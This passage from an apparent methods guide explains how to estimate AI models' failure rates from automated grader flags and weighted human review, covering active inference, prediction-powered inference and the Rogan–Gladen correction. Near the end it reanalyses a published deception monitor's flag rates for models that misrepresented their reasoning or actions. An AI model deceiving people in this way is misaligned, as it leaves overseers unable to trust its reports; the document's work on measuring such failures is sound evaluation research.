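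The solution is to make the selection partly random. Farquhar and colleagues suggest two ways to do this. One converts the uncertainty scores into probabilities, so that less certain transcripts are more likely to be picked but every transcript has some chance. The other picks a transcript at random with some small probability ε and otherwise takes the most uncertain one left. Both methods remove the bias, but a small ε produces large weights. With ε at 0.1, about 40 of 400 reviews are random, so a transcript that never reaches the top of the list has about a 0.4% chance of selection. Finding one failure among such transcripts would raise the estimate by about 2.5 percentage points, which is more than the true failure rate.

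### Active statistical inference

Inverse-probability weighting uses the grader's scores to choose transcripts but then ignores its verdicts. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, use both. Their method starts from the grader's prediction for every transcript and uses the human labels to correct it. If fᵢ is the grader's prediction, the estimate is

(1/N) × Σ [ fᵢ + (yᵢ − fᵢ) × ξᵢ/πᵢ ],

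summed over all N transcripts. For an unread transcript, ξᵢ is 0 and only the prediction counts. For one that reviewers read, the formula adds the difference between the human label and the prediction, multiplied by the weight.

A team would apply the method as follows:

1. The grader gives every transcript a prediction, here 1 for a flag and 0 for no flag, and an uncertainty score uᵢ.
2. The evaluator sets each chance πᵢ in proportion to uᵢ, scaled so that the chances add up to the number of reviews the team can afford.
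3. The evaluator mixes these chances with equal ones, so that none is close to zero.
4. A computer makes a separate random draw for each transcript, and reviewers label the ones it selects.
5. The evaluator computes the estimate and a confidence interval.

The estimate is unbiased for the same reason as before. Averaged over possible draws, each term equals fᵢ + (yᵢ − fᵢ), which is yᵢ. The prediction cancels out, so a bad grader makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. Unlike the Rogan–Gladen correction, this method doesn't require the team to know the grader's sensitivity and specificity.

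Zrnic and Candès give the variance as

(1/N) × ( Var(y) + E[ (y − f)² × (1/π − 1) ] ),

where E denotes the average over transcripts. The first term reflects the fact that the transcripts are themselves a sample of what the model might do. It drops out if the team wants the failure rate only for the 10,000 transcripts it has, which is how the standard errors below treat it. The second term shows when the method works well. Where the grader is right, y − f is zero and a small chance of selection costs nothing. Where the grader is wrong, a small chance is expensive.

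To minimise the variance for a fixed number of reviews, the evaluator should make each transcript's chance of review proportional to the square root of its expected squared error, by the same reasoning as in Neyman allocation. When both the verdict and the label are yes or no, the squared error is 1 if the verdict is wrong and 0 if it is right. The expected squared error is then the probability that the verdict is wrong, so the best chance of review is proportional to the square root of that probability.

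Nobody knows in advance the probability that a verdict is wrong, so Zrnic and Candès use an uncertainty score in its place. For yes-or-no labels it is u = 2·min(p, 1 − p), where p is the grader's score. For a calibrated grader with a threshold of 0.5, u is twice the probability of a wrong verdict, whereas the theory uses the square root of that probability. The practical rule therefore gives confident verdicts somewhat fewer reviews than the theory recommends, even when the grader's scores are perfectly calibrated.

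### Prediction-powered inference as the case of equal chances

If every transcript has the same chance of selection, the method becomes prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. The estimate is then essentially the grader's flag rate plus the average difference between human labels and the grader's verdicts in a random sample.

Adding the grader's verdicts can make the estimate less precise. In the worked example, the grader is wrong on 303 transcripts. If each transcript has a 4% chance of being reviewed, the standard error is √(303 × 24) / 10,000, or 0.85 points. Ignoring the grader is the same as predicting "no failure" every time, which is wrong on only 223 transcripts and gives a standard error of 0.73 points. A grader can be very useful for ranking transcripts even if its verdicts are too crude to use as predictions.

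A simple fix, which later papers call power tuning, is to multiply every prediction by a constant λ, chosen to minimize the variance of the estimate. Setting λ to 0 ignores the grader, and setting it to 1 leaves its predictions unchanged. The estimate stays unbiased for any λ fixed in advance. In the worked example, when every transcript is equally likely to be reviewed, the best λ is 0.4, the grader's precision, so each flag counts as 0.4 of a failure. This lowers the standard error from 0.85 to 0.62 points. However, the evaluator has to estimate λ from labels, and a small sample of rare failures gives only a rough value.

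### Weighting in the worked example

Suppose the transcripts in the four score bands have representative scores of 0.9, 0.65, 0.35 and 0.02. The transcripts' uncertainties add up to 960, so the evaluator multiplies each uncertainty by 400/960 to get an expected 400 reviews.

| Score band | Representative score | Uncertainty | Chance of selection | Expected reviews | Transcripts that each one read stands for |
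|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and above | 0.9 | 0.2 | 8.3% | 17 | 12 |
| 0.5 to below 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.7 | 29.2% | 58 | 3.4 |
| 0.2 to below 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.7 | 29.2% | 175 | 3.4 |
| Below 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 1.7% | 150 | 60 |

The computer makes a separate random draw for each transcript, so the number of reviews varies, typically by about 18 either way. The team should allow time for extra reviews.

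Suppose the draw selects exactly 17, 58, 175 and 150 transcripts, and reviewers find 10, 12, 5 and 1 failures in the four bands. The plain average is 28 / 400, or 7%. Inverse-probability weighting gives

10 × 12 + 12 × 3.43 + 5 × 3.43 + 1 × 60 = 238 failures,

or 2.38%. With the grader's verdicts as predictions, the count starts from its 400 flags. Reviewers found 7 false alarms in the top band and 46 in the next, which remove 84 and 158 flags. The 5 missed failures in the third band add 17, and the one in the bottom band adds 60. The total is 235, or 2.35%.

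The one failure in the bottom band accounts for 0.6 percentage points of that estimate. The estimate would have been 1.75% if the sample from that band had contained no failures, and 2.95% if it had contained two.

The standard error depends heavily on how the evaluator sets each transcript's chance of review. The table uses the grader's yes-or-no verdict as the prediction, without power tuning, and an expected total of 400 reviews.

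| How the evaluator sets the chances | Chance in the bottom band | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for all transcripts | 4.0% | 0.85 |
| In proportion to uncertainty | 1.7% | 0.63 |
| Half by uncertainty, half equal | 2.8% | 0.60 |
| In proportion to the square root of uncertainty | 3.1% | 0.60 |
| In proportion to the square root of each band's true error rate | 2.7% | 0.49 |

Under the uncertainty rule, two-thirds of the variance comes from the 45 failures in the bottom band. Mixing in equal chances of review helps because it moves about 105 reviews into that band. Taking the square root of the uncertainty works about as well and uses no additional information.

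The last row shows an ideal rule that a team could only approximate, because it depends on error rates that nobody knows beforehand. Reviewers following it would read more of the top band than under any other rule, and much less of the third band than under the three rules based on uncertainty, because the grader is wrong on 40% of its most confident flags but only 3% of transcripts scored between 0.2 and 0.5.

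None of the practical rules beats the earlier proportional stratified sample, which has a standard error of 0.58 points on the same basis. The scores in the example are poorly calibrated, and the stratified sample uses them only to form groups. Active statistical inference is more useful when the scores vary a lot within each group and closely track the grader's errors, or when the team has labels from an earlier evaluation that show where the grader makes mistakes.

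Zrnic and Candès found much larger gains on real data. In one test, they used a Pew Research Center survey taken after the 2020 US presidential election to estimate how many people approved of each candidate's political messaging. A model trained on half of the responses predicted approval from people's backgrounds. For a given interval width, the method needed over 85% fewer responses than random sampling without predictions for Joe Biden and over 70% fewer for Donald Trump. It needed about 25% fewer than prediction-powered inference for both, so most of the reduction came from the predictions rather than from choosing whom to ask. Choosing whom to ask mattered more in a test on census data about age and income, where the method needed over 60% fewer responses than prediction-powered inference.

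Approval of a politician is a common answer, and a person's background predicts it well. Evaluators looking for rare failures should expect smaller savings, at least until they have tested their grader's scores.

### Poor uncertainty scores

The method is least reliable when the grader is too confident. Suppose the grader in the worked example gave transcripts in the bottom band a score of 0.001 instead of 0.02. Their chance of selection would fall to 0.13%, and reviewers would read only about 12 of the 9,000. In 94% of draws, they would find no failure there, and the estimate would usually be near 1.8%. In the other 6%, a single failure would add 7.7 percentage points to the estimate. The estimate would still be unbiased, but its standard error would be 1.9 points, more than twice that of a random sample chosen without a grader. If the evaluator assigned half the reviews by giving every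 transcript an equal chance of selection, the standard error would drop to 0.60 points.

Li and colleagues, whose mixture of uncertain and random selection appeared in the previous section, measured in several settings how much a poor error estimate reduces precision. They report effective sample size, the number of labels that equal-chance sampling would need to match a method's precision. In one simulation with 7,000 items and 1,400 labels, they built an error estimate that was too low in one region and too high elsewhere. Using that estimate to choose which items to label gave an effective sample size of 1,213, about 13% below the 1,400 that equal-chance sampling would have given. Their robust method reached 1,491.

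They also used annotations by GPT-4o, a 2024 language model, on three tasks: political bias in news articles, politeness in online requests and misinformation in headlines. They set each item's chance of selection in proportion to one minus the model's stated confidence. The model was often overconfident, so some items had a tiny chance of selection and the intervals were often wide. The robust method was almost never worse than equal chances or selection by confidence alone, and sometimes it was much better than both.

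The robust method needs an estimate of where the grader errs to set how far it moves toward equal chances. Li and colleagues got this estimate by labelling every item in an initial batch, which counted toward the total budget. When the batch was small, selection by estimated error was much less precise than equal-chance sampling, and the robust method stayed close to equal chances. As the batch grew, the robust method relied more on the estimated errors. It is guaranteed to do at least as well as both alternatives when samples are large, but for smaller samples the evidence comes from the experiments.

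They recommend a different mixture from the simple average in the previous section. The geometric version sets

π ∝ (π_unc)^(1−ρ) × (π_unif)^ρ,

where ∝ means "in proportion to". When ρ is 0.5, this is the square-root rule from the table above, which may be part of the reason it did best in their comparison. It has a drawback for graders that give scores of exactly 0 or 1. Zero uncertainty gives zero chance under this rule unless ρ is 1, so such transcripts would drop out of the sample altogether. A team that uses it should set a minimum chance as well.

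Ma and Candès (2026), in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, go further by fitting a smooth curve that converts a transcript's uncertainty score into its chance of selection. Among the curves that stay within the budget, OPAL picks the one that gives the failure-rate estimate the smallest estimated variance. Because transcripts with similar scores get similar chances, a single badly wrong score does less harm. The form of the curve also keeps every chance above zero.

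OPAL's main experiments compare two groups, which is a slightly different problem from estimating one rate. An evaluator would face this problem when estimating how much more often one model fails than another. The best reviews for estimating each rate separately may not be the best for comparing them, and OPAL chooses reviews for the comparison directly.

In the largest test, Ma and Candès compared how often patients under and over 40 had an enlarged heart, using 19,596 patients with chest X-rays and an existing image classifier. They could label between 10% and 20% of the patients. OPAL's estimates were as precise as those from nearly three times as many random labels used without predictions. They also varied less from one draw to the next than the other methods' estimates.

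A harder test used a classifier to detect a subtype of breast cancer in 746 tissue images. The classifier was right about 80% of the time but missed many cases in the smaller group of patients. Selecting in proportion to uncertainty gave an effective sample size about equal to the number of labels, so combining the predictions with this selection had no benefit. OPAL did better, especially with more labels.

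In a simulation, the precision of the estimates depended on the quality of the uncertainty scores. With 2,000 labels from 9,800 items and groups of unequal size, OPAL's effective sample size was 3,500 using the true uncertainties and 2,750 using estimated ones. With estimated uncertainties, both prediction-powered inference and selection in proportion to uncertainty gave wider intervals than using the labels alone, much as the grader's verdicts made the estimate worse in the worked example.

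All of these tests measured quantities far more common than most safety failures. With a failure rate near 2% and 400 reviews, OPAL would have few errors to learn a curve from. A team in that position would probably do better to mix in a large share of uniform random sampling and save the learned methods for later evaluations, when it has labels from earlier ones.

### Choosing transcripts one at a time

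So far, the evaluator has set each transcript's chance of being reviewed before anyone starts reading. A team may instead want to adjust these chances as it reads. If the first 50 reviews show that the grader often misreads one kind of task, it makes sense to read more of those transcripts. But averaging the early and late labels causes bias, as Liu and colleagues found when they pooled a pilot with a later sample.

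Correct weights avoid this bias. Farquhar and colleagues derive them for a team that picks transcripts one at a time, without repeats. At each pick, the team gives each remaining transcript i a chance qᵢ of being picked, which may depend on every earlier label. Dividing the new label by qᵢ gives an unbiased estimate of the number of failures among the remaining transcripts, by the same argument as for inverse-probability weighting. Adding the number of failures already found and dividing by N gives an unbiased estimate of the failure rate.

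Each pick produces one such estimate, and the team can average them. A plain average gives too much weight to early picks, so Farquhar and colleagues adjust it. If the team reads M transcripts in total, the label from pick number m gets the weight

v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × ( 1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1 ),

and the estimate is the average of the weighted labels. If every remaining transcript has the same chance, every weight is 1. The weights are also 1 if the team reads the entire set.

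In the worked example, suppose we pick the first transcript with probability proportional to its uncertainty. A transcript from the bottom band would get a weight of 2.34. After dividing by the 400 reviews, it would stand for about 59 transcripts, almost the same as the 60 in the earlier design. A transcript scored 0.65 would get a weight of 0.17 and stand for about four.

Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) use these weights to measure a model's errors. In transcript review, the model is the grader, and each label records whether its verdict was wrong. *Active Testing*, their paper, warns that picking the least certain cases without weighting them will probably make a model look worse than it is, especially if the model is overconfident. An unweighted sample of this kind is therefore a poor way to compare two graders when one is more overconfident than the other.

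Kossen and colleagues would ideally pick each case with a probability proportional to its expected error. To estimate that error, they train a second model, a surrogate, to predict the human labels, and retrain it as labels come in. A case gets a high chance of being picked if the surrogate's predictions suggest that the grader's verdict is probably wrong. The researchers generally advise against using the grader itself as the surrogate, because its predictions would always match its verdicts. A different type of model is more likely to make different mistakes, which matters because language-model graders often make the same confident errors, as the previous section showed. The weights keep the estimate unbiased even if the surrogate is poor, but the estimate is then less precise.

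Zrnic and Candès also have a sequential version, which goes through the items in order and updates the predictions as it goes. In the Pew survey, they started with a model trained on only ten responses. Without updates, choosing people by uncertainty could do worse than choosing them at random. Updating the model after every 100 new responses cut the number of responses needed by around 30% to 35% compared with prediction-powered inference.

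A busy team could easily break the rules of these methods. The team must fix both the chance of picking a transcript and the grader's prediction for it before anyone reads that transcript. If the team revises its rubric after reading a transcript and then uses the grader's new verdict as the prediction for it, the correction will be too small. With the weights above, the team must also fix the number of reviews in advance, because stopping as soon as the estimate falls below an agreed limit would bias the result toward passing the model.

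### Rare failures and normal intervals

The usual 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The team estimates the standard error from the transcripts it has read. For the formula with the grader's predictions, Ma and Candès give a version for a fixed set:

(1/N) × √( Σ (1 − πᵢ)(yᵢ − fᵢ)²/πᵢ² ),

with the sum over the transcripts that reviewers read. In the draw described earlier, where the estimate was 2.35%, this gives 0.70 points and an interval from 1.0% to 3.7%.

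The interval relies on the estimate being roughly normally distributed, which holds when the estimate is the sum of many small contributions. Zrnic and Candès require the Lindeberg condition for their sequential method, which rules out cases where one item contributes a disproportionate share of the variance. Rare failures with large weights come close to violating this condition.

In the worked example, about 47% of samples contain none of the 45 failures in the bottom band. If the draw above had missed the one failure it found there, the estimate would have dropped to 1.75% and its estimated standard error from 0.70 to 0.37 points. The estimate would have been further from the truth but looked nearly twice as precise. By a rough calculation, the 95% interval would contain the true rate in only about 91% of draws, and almost all the intervals that missed it would be too low. If the grader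 scored the bottom band at 0.001 and the evaluator did not mix in equal chances of selection, the interval would contain the true rate in only about two-thirds of draws.

The same problem can appear on real data. When Ma and Candès estimated how a structural property of proteins relates to a chemical one, intervals from both uncertainty-based methods sometimes contained the true value less often than the intended 90% if there were few labels. This stopped happening with at least 500 labels. For rare failures, the number of errors that reviewers find among the heavily weighted transcripts is a better guide to whether the intervals are reliable than the number of labels.

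A team can check the low-scoring band separately. In this example, every transcript in that band has the same chance of being reviewed, so the reviewed ones are a simple random sample of the band and the rule of three applies. If reviewers read 150 of them and find no failures, up to 2% of the band could still be failures. That would be 180 transcripts, or 1.8 percentage points of the overall failure rate.

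Limiting the weights before the draw also helps. If every transcript has at least a 2.5% chance of selection, no reviewed transcript represents more than 40 transcripts, and one unexpected failure changes the estimate by at most 0.4 percentage points. In the worked example, this minimum takes 225 of the 400 reviews, leaving 175 for the three smaller bands. Capping the weights after the team has seen the labels makes the estimate look more stable, but it biases the failure rate downward because it shrinks the contribution of the failures that the grader confidently missed.

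### Keeping a record of the draw

The evaluator has to save the weights when selecting transcripts, because nobody can reconstruct them from the labels alone. The record should cover every transcript, including the unselected ones, because the estimate uses the grader's predictions for all of them. For each transcript, the record needs the grader's score and verdict, the chance of selection, and whether the transcript was selected. If the team picks transcripts one at a time, the record also needs the order of the picks, the chance of selection at each pick, and the version of the grader and rubric in use.

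To let someone else repeat the selection, the evaluator should save the random seed (the number that determines the computer's random draws), the code, and the list of transcripts in its original order. It is best to fix the seed before looking at the selection. Otherwise, a team could try several seeds and keep the sample that looked easiest to read, which would make the recorded chances of selection wrong.

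The estimate does not cover transcripts that the team removed before the draw, such as those from crashed runs, so the record should also list these transcripts and the reasons for removing them.

Selected transcripts that nobody read need a separate entry. Suppose reviewers skip five of the 150 selected transcripts in the bottom band because they are too long. Each stands for 60 transcripts, so together the five could add anything from 0 to 3 percentage points to the failure rate. Counting them as clean gives the lowest possible rate. Raising the weights of the other 145 to make up for them assumes that long transcripts fail as often as short ones, which is doubtful when agents that get into trouble tend to run for longer. Reading the five is usually the easiest solution. If that is impossible, the team should report how many transcripts it skipped and how much they could change the failure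 rate.

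## Correcting the flag rate for the grader's errors

The methods so far require people to read transcripts from the set whose failure rate they want to know. Sometimes an evaluator has only the grader's flags for a new set and a record of the same grader's errors on an earlier set. If the evaluator knows the grader's sensitivity and specificity, they can estimate the failure rate from the flag rate. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from screening test results.

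### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Some flags are correct and some are false alarms. If θ is the failure rate, correct flags make up θ × sensitivity of all transcripts, and false alarms make up (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity). Together they give

flag rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

θ = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

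The numerator is the flag rate minus the false-alarm rate (1 − specificity). The denominator is the gap between how often the grader flags failures and how often it flags clean transcripts. If the gap were zero, the flags would contain no information about the failure rate.

In the worked example, the correction recovers the true rate:

(0.04 + 0.97545 − 1) / (0.71749 + 0.97545 − 1) = 0.01545 / 0.69294 = 2.23%.

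Rounding the specificity to 97.5% changes the estimate to 2.17%. An error of one percentage point in the specificity moves the estimate by about 1.4 points, while the same error in the sensitivity moves it by only 0.03 points. The specificity has a much larger effect because it applies to 9,777 clean transcripts, while the sensitivity applies to just 223 failures.

### Which samples can supply the error rates

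Sensitivity is calculated only from failures and specificity only from clean transcripts. A validation set can therefore contain any mix of failures and clean transcripts, as long as each group resembles the same group in the new set. For example, a team can add known failures if it did not find them through the grader's flags.

Choosing the validation set by the grader's verdict causes verification bias. Suppose the team in the worked example reads 200 flagged and 200 unflagged transcripts. It should expect 80 failures among the flagged transcripts and about 1.3 among the unflagged ones. Without weights, the team would estimate that the grader flags 80 of 81.3 failures (98% sensitivity) and leaves 199 of 319 clean transcripts unflagged (62% specificity). With those values, the correction gives a failure rate of −55%.

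Weighting each checked transcript by the inverse of its selection probability (2 if flagged, 48 if unflagged) restores the true values. But the weighted counts already add up to 223 failures, or 2.23%, so the team doesn't need the correction, which would give the same rate.

The correction is more useful when the error rates come from another evaluation. Suppose the same grader, with the same sensitivity and specificity, scores a second model that fails in 10% of runs. The grader would flag 9.4% of the runs, and the correction would recover the 10%. If the team instead assumed that the shares of failures among flagged and unflagged transcripts were the same as for the first model, it would estimate 4.3%. Prediction-powered inference with the first model's labels would give 7.6%.

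*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in a simulation. They fixed the share of correct answers at 50% in the test set and varied it from 25% to 75% in the validation set. Of the five estimators they compared, only the Rogan–Gladen correction stayed unbiased throughout.

This advantage depends on the grader having the same error rates in both sets, for failures and for clean transcripts. Lee, Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that the rates may differ if response length, style or type of prompt affects the grader differently. For example, the grader's sensitivity would be lower for a new model whose failures are subtler. They suggest measuring error rates separately for groups such as short and long responses, correcting each group's flag rate and then combining the results. Updating the grader can also make the old error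 rates wrong.

### An interval that includes both sources of uncertainty

A corrected estimate is uncertain because the new set is only a sample of what the model might do, and because the sensitivity and specificity come from a limited number of human labels. The variance formula that Lee, Zeng and colleagues use covers both:

[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁ ] / (Se + Sp − 1)².

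Here p is the flag rate among n new transcripts, Se and Sp are the grader's sensitivity and specificity, and the validation set contains m₀ clean transcripts and m₁ failures. To make the 95% interval more reliable in small samples, the method first adds one right and one wrong verdict to each validation group, and about two flags and two non-flags to the new set. It also shifts the interval's centre slightly and cuts the interval off at 0% and 100%.

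Suppose an earlier evaluation gave the team 350 clean transcripts and 50 failures, and the grader had flagged nine of the clean transcripts and 36 of the failures. For the 10,000 transcripts in the worked example, the corrected estimate of the failure rate is 2.1%, with an interval from 0% to 4.3%. About 94% of the variance comes from uncertainty in the specificity, so running the grader on more transcripts would barely narrow the interval.

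Because the two groups contribute so unequally, their sizes matter. The best division is approximately

m₀/m₁ = (1/p − 1) × √( (1 − Sp)/(1 − Se) ).

The team doesn't know the grader's sensitivity and specificity beforehand, so it starts with a small pilot, such as ten transcripts of each kind, and uses the results to divide the remaining labels. With the true error rates from the worked example, the rule gives a ratio of about seven to one, or 350 clean transcripts and 50 failures. The standard error is then 1.22 percentage points, compared with 1.57 for 200 of each. The rule assumes that sensitivity and specificity are both close to 1, but the exact optimum, about 375 clean transcripts and 25 failures, gives only a slightly lower standard error.

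The team can't tell which transcripts are failures without reading them, and it would need to read about 2,240 randomly chosen transcripts to find 50 failures. The adaptive rule is therefore mainly useful to teams that already have labelled transcripts. When failures are rare, though, the clean transcripts matter most, and they are easy to find.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues' main simulation used a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, 1,000 test items and 200 human labels. They ran it 10,000 times at each of 21 true rates from 0% to 100%. Intervals that ignored the judge's errors almost never contained the true rate at all but a few of these rates, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

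Another test of the method used Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. The task was to estimate how often each of six models from 2023 won, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and the human votes treated as correct. In each of 100 random splits, 10% of the votes served as the validation set. The correction reduced the bias for all six models, and the intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of splits. But the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide on average, too wide to separate models of similar strength.

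The correction did not always improve the ranking of the six models. The table shows how often each method put all six in the right order.

| Judge | Share of votes used for validation | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

GPT-4.1's raw verdicts already ranked the models well, so with few labels, the noise the correction added outweighed the bias it removed. A team that only wants to know which of two models fails more often may do better with the raw flag rates if it has good reason to think the grader errs at similar rates on both models.

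The method also works for graders with more than two categories, such as the four refusal categories of Dubois and colleagues. The team builds a matrix of how often the grader assigns each category to transcripts that truly belong to each one, then inverts it. This requires enough labelled examples of every category. In a simulation with six categories and 200 labels, Lee, Zeng and colleagues found that the correction greatly reduced the effect of the judge's bias towards the middle categories, but the corrected counts varied more between runs.

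### When human review alone is more precise

A team with 400 human labels could also ignore the grader and calculate the failure rate directly from a random sample. Lee, Zeng and colleagues work out when the correction is better. With a large random validation set and unlimited grader verdicts, it has the lower variance if

θ(1 − θ) > [ (1 − θ) × Sp(1 − Sp) + θ × Se(1 − Se) ] / (Se + Sp − 1)².

In the worked example, the left side is 0.022 and the right side is 0.058. The correction would need about 2.7 times as many labels as human review alone to reach the same precision. If the grader's sensitivity and specificity were equal, both would have to be about 98% for the correction to need fewer labels than human review alone at this failure rate. If half of all transcripts were failures, about 85% would be enough.

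None of the seven judges that Lee, Zeng and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena comparisons met the condition, although stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark. Both tests measured win rates, which are usually much closer to 50% than safety failure rates, so the condition is harder to meet in most safety evaluations.

The correction does badly here partly because it ignores how many failures the validation set contains. Ignoring that count makes sense when the validation set comes from another model. But when the set is a random sample of the transcripts the team wants to measure, the count is direct evidence of the failure rate, and the team should use it. Methods that combine the count with the grader's verdicts, such as prediction-powered inference with power tuning, are at least as precise in large samples as using the human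 labels alone.

How much the grader's verdicts help depends on R², which in Kim's formula measures how well they account for the human labels. For the yes-or-no verdicts in the worked example, R² is 0.27, so even with unlimited verdicts the team would need human labels on about 290 randomly chosen transcripts to match the precision of 400 without the grader.

*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of removing the judge's bias can cut the number of human labels by more than half. The savings in the paper's experiments were even smaller.

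The limit is easy to check for yes-or-no verdicts. Suppose a grader makes at least as many errors as the model has failures. The grader's errors are missed failures plus false alarms, and the model's failures are missed failures plus correct flags, so there are at least as many false alarms as correct flags. The precision r is therefore at most 1/2. For any grader that is better than chance, R² is at most (r − θ)/(1 − θ), which is then less than 1/2.

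The grader in the worked example is in this position, since it made 303 errors and there were only 223 failures. Many safety graders will be too, because if a model fails in 1% of runs, its grader must be wrong in less than 1% of them to get past the limit. As models fail less often, graders have to become more accurate just to save the same share of human work.

Choosing which transcripts people read can reduce the number of labels needed even further. In the worked example, Neyman allocation needs about 155 labels to match 400 random ones, a saving of 61%. The smaller saving calculated above assumes that the labels are a random sample and that the team uses only the grader's yes-or-no verdicts.

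### Constrained likelihood for imperfect judges

With few labels, the estimated sensitivity and specificity can be far from the truth, and these errors carry over into the corrected failure rate. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate all three quantities together. Their method uses a small set with both human labels and verdicts, and a large set with verdicts only. It applies maximum likelihood estimation, which chooses the failure rate, sensitivity and specificity that make the observed counts in both sets most probable.

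The method's new feature is that it constrains the grader's sensitivity and false-alarm rate. It calculates a 75% credible interval for each from the human labels and only considers values inside those intervals. If a random sample from the worked example contained nine failures and the grader had flagged six, the method would only consider sensitivities between about 47% and 80%. More labels make the intervals narrower. The constraints make the estimate less variable, but they can bias it if the true error rates lie outside the intervals.

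Shen and colleagues tested the method on toxic online comments and on SafeRLHF, a dataset of chatbot responses with human safety labels. Its mean squared error, which combines bias and variance, was up to about 9% lower than that of leading alternatives, including a version of prediction-powered inference. A stratified version, which applies the method separately to groups with different judge confidence, reduced this error by up to about 23% on the comments and by more than 30% on SafeRLHF when labels were scarce.

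These gains are useful but modest. A 9% reduction in mean squared error makes the typical error about 5% smaller, and a 30% reduction makes it about 16% smaller. Grouping transcripts by the grader's confidence contributed more than the constraints did, and a team can also group them this way with ordinary stratified sampling.

The theory covers a simpler case, in which the team fixes the sensitivity and false-alarm rate at single values. If those values are slightly wrong, collecting more data does not remove the resulting bias, so the unconstrained method becomes more accurate with enough data. As with the Rogan–Gladen correction, an error in the false-alarm rate causes most of the bias when failures are rare.

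There is less evidence about rare failures. The controlled simulations in the main comparison used failure rates between 40% and 60%, and Shen and colleagues note that the grader's error rates are hard to estimate when the labelled set contains few failures. They report how accurate the corrected estimate is, but not whether a confidence interval around it would contain the true rate. A team that has to report an interval for a 2% failure rate should probably use a stratified random sample instead.

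### OpenAI's deception monitor

The correction can also show how much a published flag rate depends on unstated details. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes an automated monitor that read models' private reasoning to find deceptive responses, meaning those that misrepresented the model's reasoning or actions. In a large set of conversations representative of real use, the monitor flagged about 4.8% of responses from o3 and about 2.1% from a near-final version of GPT-5-thinking.

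These are flag rates, but readers can easily mistake them for deception rates. For example, *Reading the Mind of the Machine* (2025), a commentary from the think tank AEI, reported that o3 "had deceptive reasoning in about 4.8 percent of responses". OpenAI estimated the monitor's precision at 81% and recall at 84% on a separate internal dataset of deceptive and non-deceptive conversations, but did not publish the monitor's specificity or the share of that dataset that was deceptive.

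If the grader's precision (0.81) and recall (0.84) were the same on real traffic, each model's deception rate would be its flag rate times 0.81/0.84. That gives 4.6% for o3 and 2.0% for GPT-5-thinking. These are close to the flag rates because the grader's misses and false alarms nearly cancel.

But precision usually falls when failures become rarer. Suppose instead that the published figures describe the monitor's performance on o3's traffic. False alarms would then make up 19% of o3's flags, or 0.91% of all its responses, which implies a false-alarm rate of 0.96% among honest responses. If this rate and the recall also applied to GPT-5-thinking, the correction would give

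(2.1 − 0.96) / (84 − 0.96) = 1.4%.

The monitor's precision on GPT-5-thinking would be only about 55%. Deception would have fallen by 70% from o3 to GPT-5-thinking, more than the 56% drop in flags.

The share of deceptive conversations in the validation dataset could change the result much more, because the false-alarm rate implied by a precision of 81% and a recall of 84% depends on that share.

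| Deceptive share of the validation dataset | Implied false-alarm rate | Corrected rate, o3 | Corrected rate, GPT-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.4% | 5.3% | 2.0% |
| 4.6% | 0.96% | 4.6% | 1.4% |
| 8% | 1.7% | 3.8% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 19.7% | −23% | −27% |

Developers often build validation sets with many more failures than real traffic contains, so the last row is plausible. A false-alarm rate of 19.7% can't apply to real traffic, where the monitor flagged less than 5% of all responses. If the dataset was half deceptive, its honest conversations must have been much harder to judge than ordinary ones, and its false-alarm rate would be useless for this correction. Publishing the four counts behind the precision and recall would let readers calculate the specificity.

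The evidence that GPT-5-thinking deceived users less often than o3 is stronger than the evidence for either model's exact rate. With the error rates from the 1.4% calculation, the two models would be equally deceptive only if the monitor's recall fell from 84% on o3 to about 26% on GPT-5-thinking. That drop would be very large, though it is possible, since OpenAI notes that the figures combine several kinds of deception and the mix differed between the models. To measure the rates more accurately, OpenAI could have people check a random sample of flagged and unflagged responses from each model.

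### Rates close to zero

When failures are very rare, even a tiny grader error rate can account for the entire result. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the model wrote new final responses to conversations representative of recent traffic, and researchers labelled them automatically. It estimates that 99.9534% of the model's outputs would comply with the harassment policy, before counting OpenAI's other safeguards. The remaining 0.0466% is 466 violations per million outputs.

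OpenAI does not report the labelling system's error rates alongside this estimate. If the estimate is an uncorrected flag rate, a specificity of 99.95% would be too low to support it, because the grader would wrongly flag 500 in a million compliant outputs, more than the 466 OpenAI reported. The next table shows the corrected rate at several specificities, assuming a sensitivity of 80%.

| Specificity | Corrected violations per million outputs |
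|---|---|
| 100% | 583 |
| 99.99% | 458 |
| 99.97% | 208 |
| 99.95% | −43 |

A difference of 0.05 percentage points in specificity is enough to change the corrected estimate from 583 violations to a negative number. If the false-alarm rate were 0.03%, measuring specificity on a random sample with a standard error of 0.005 percentage points would take about 120,000 clean outputs with human labels.

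Reading only the flagged outputs takes much less work. Reviewers could read all 466 per million, or a random sample, and remove the false alarms directly. Missed violations would still be difficult to measure. If reviewers read 10,000 random unflagged outputs and found no violations, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of missed violations would be 0.03%, or 300 per million.

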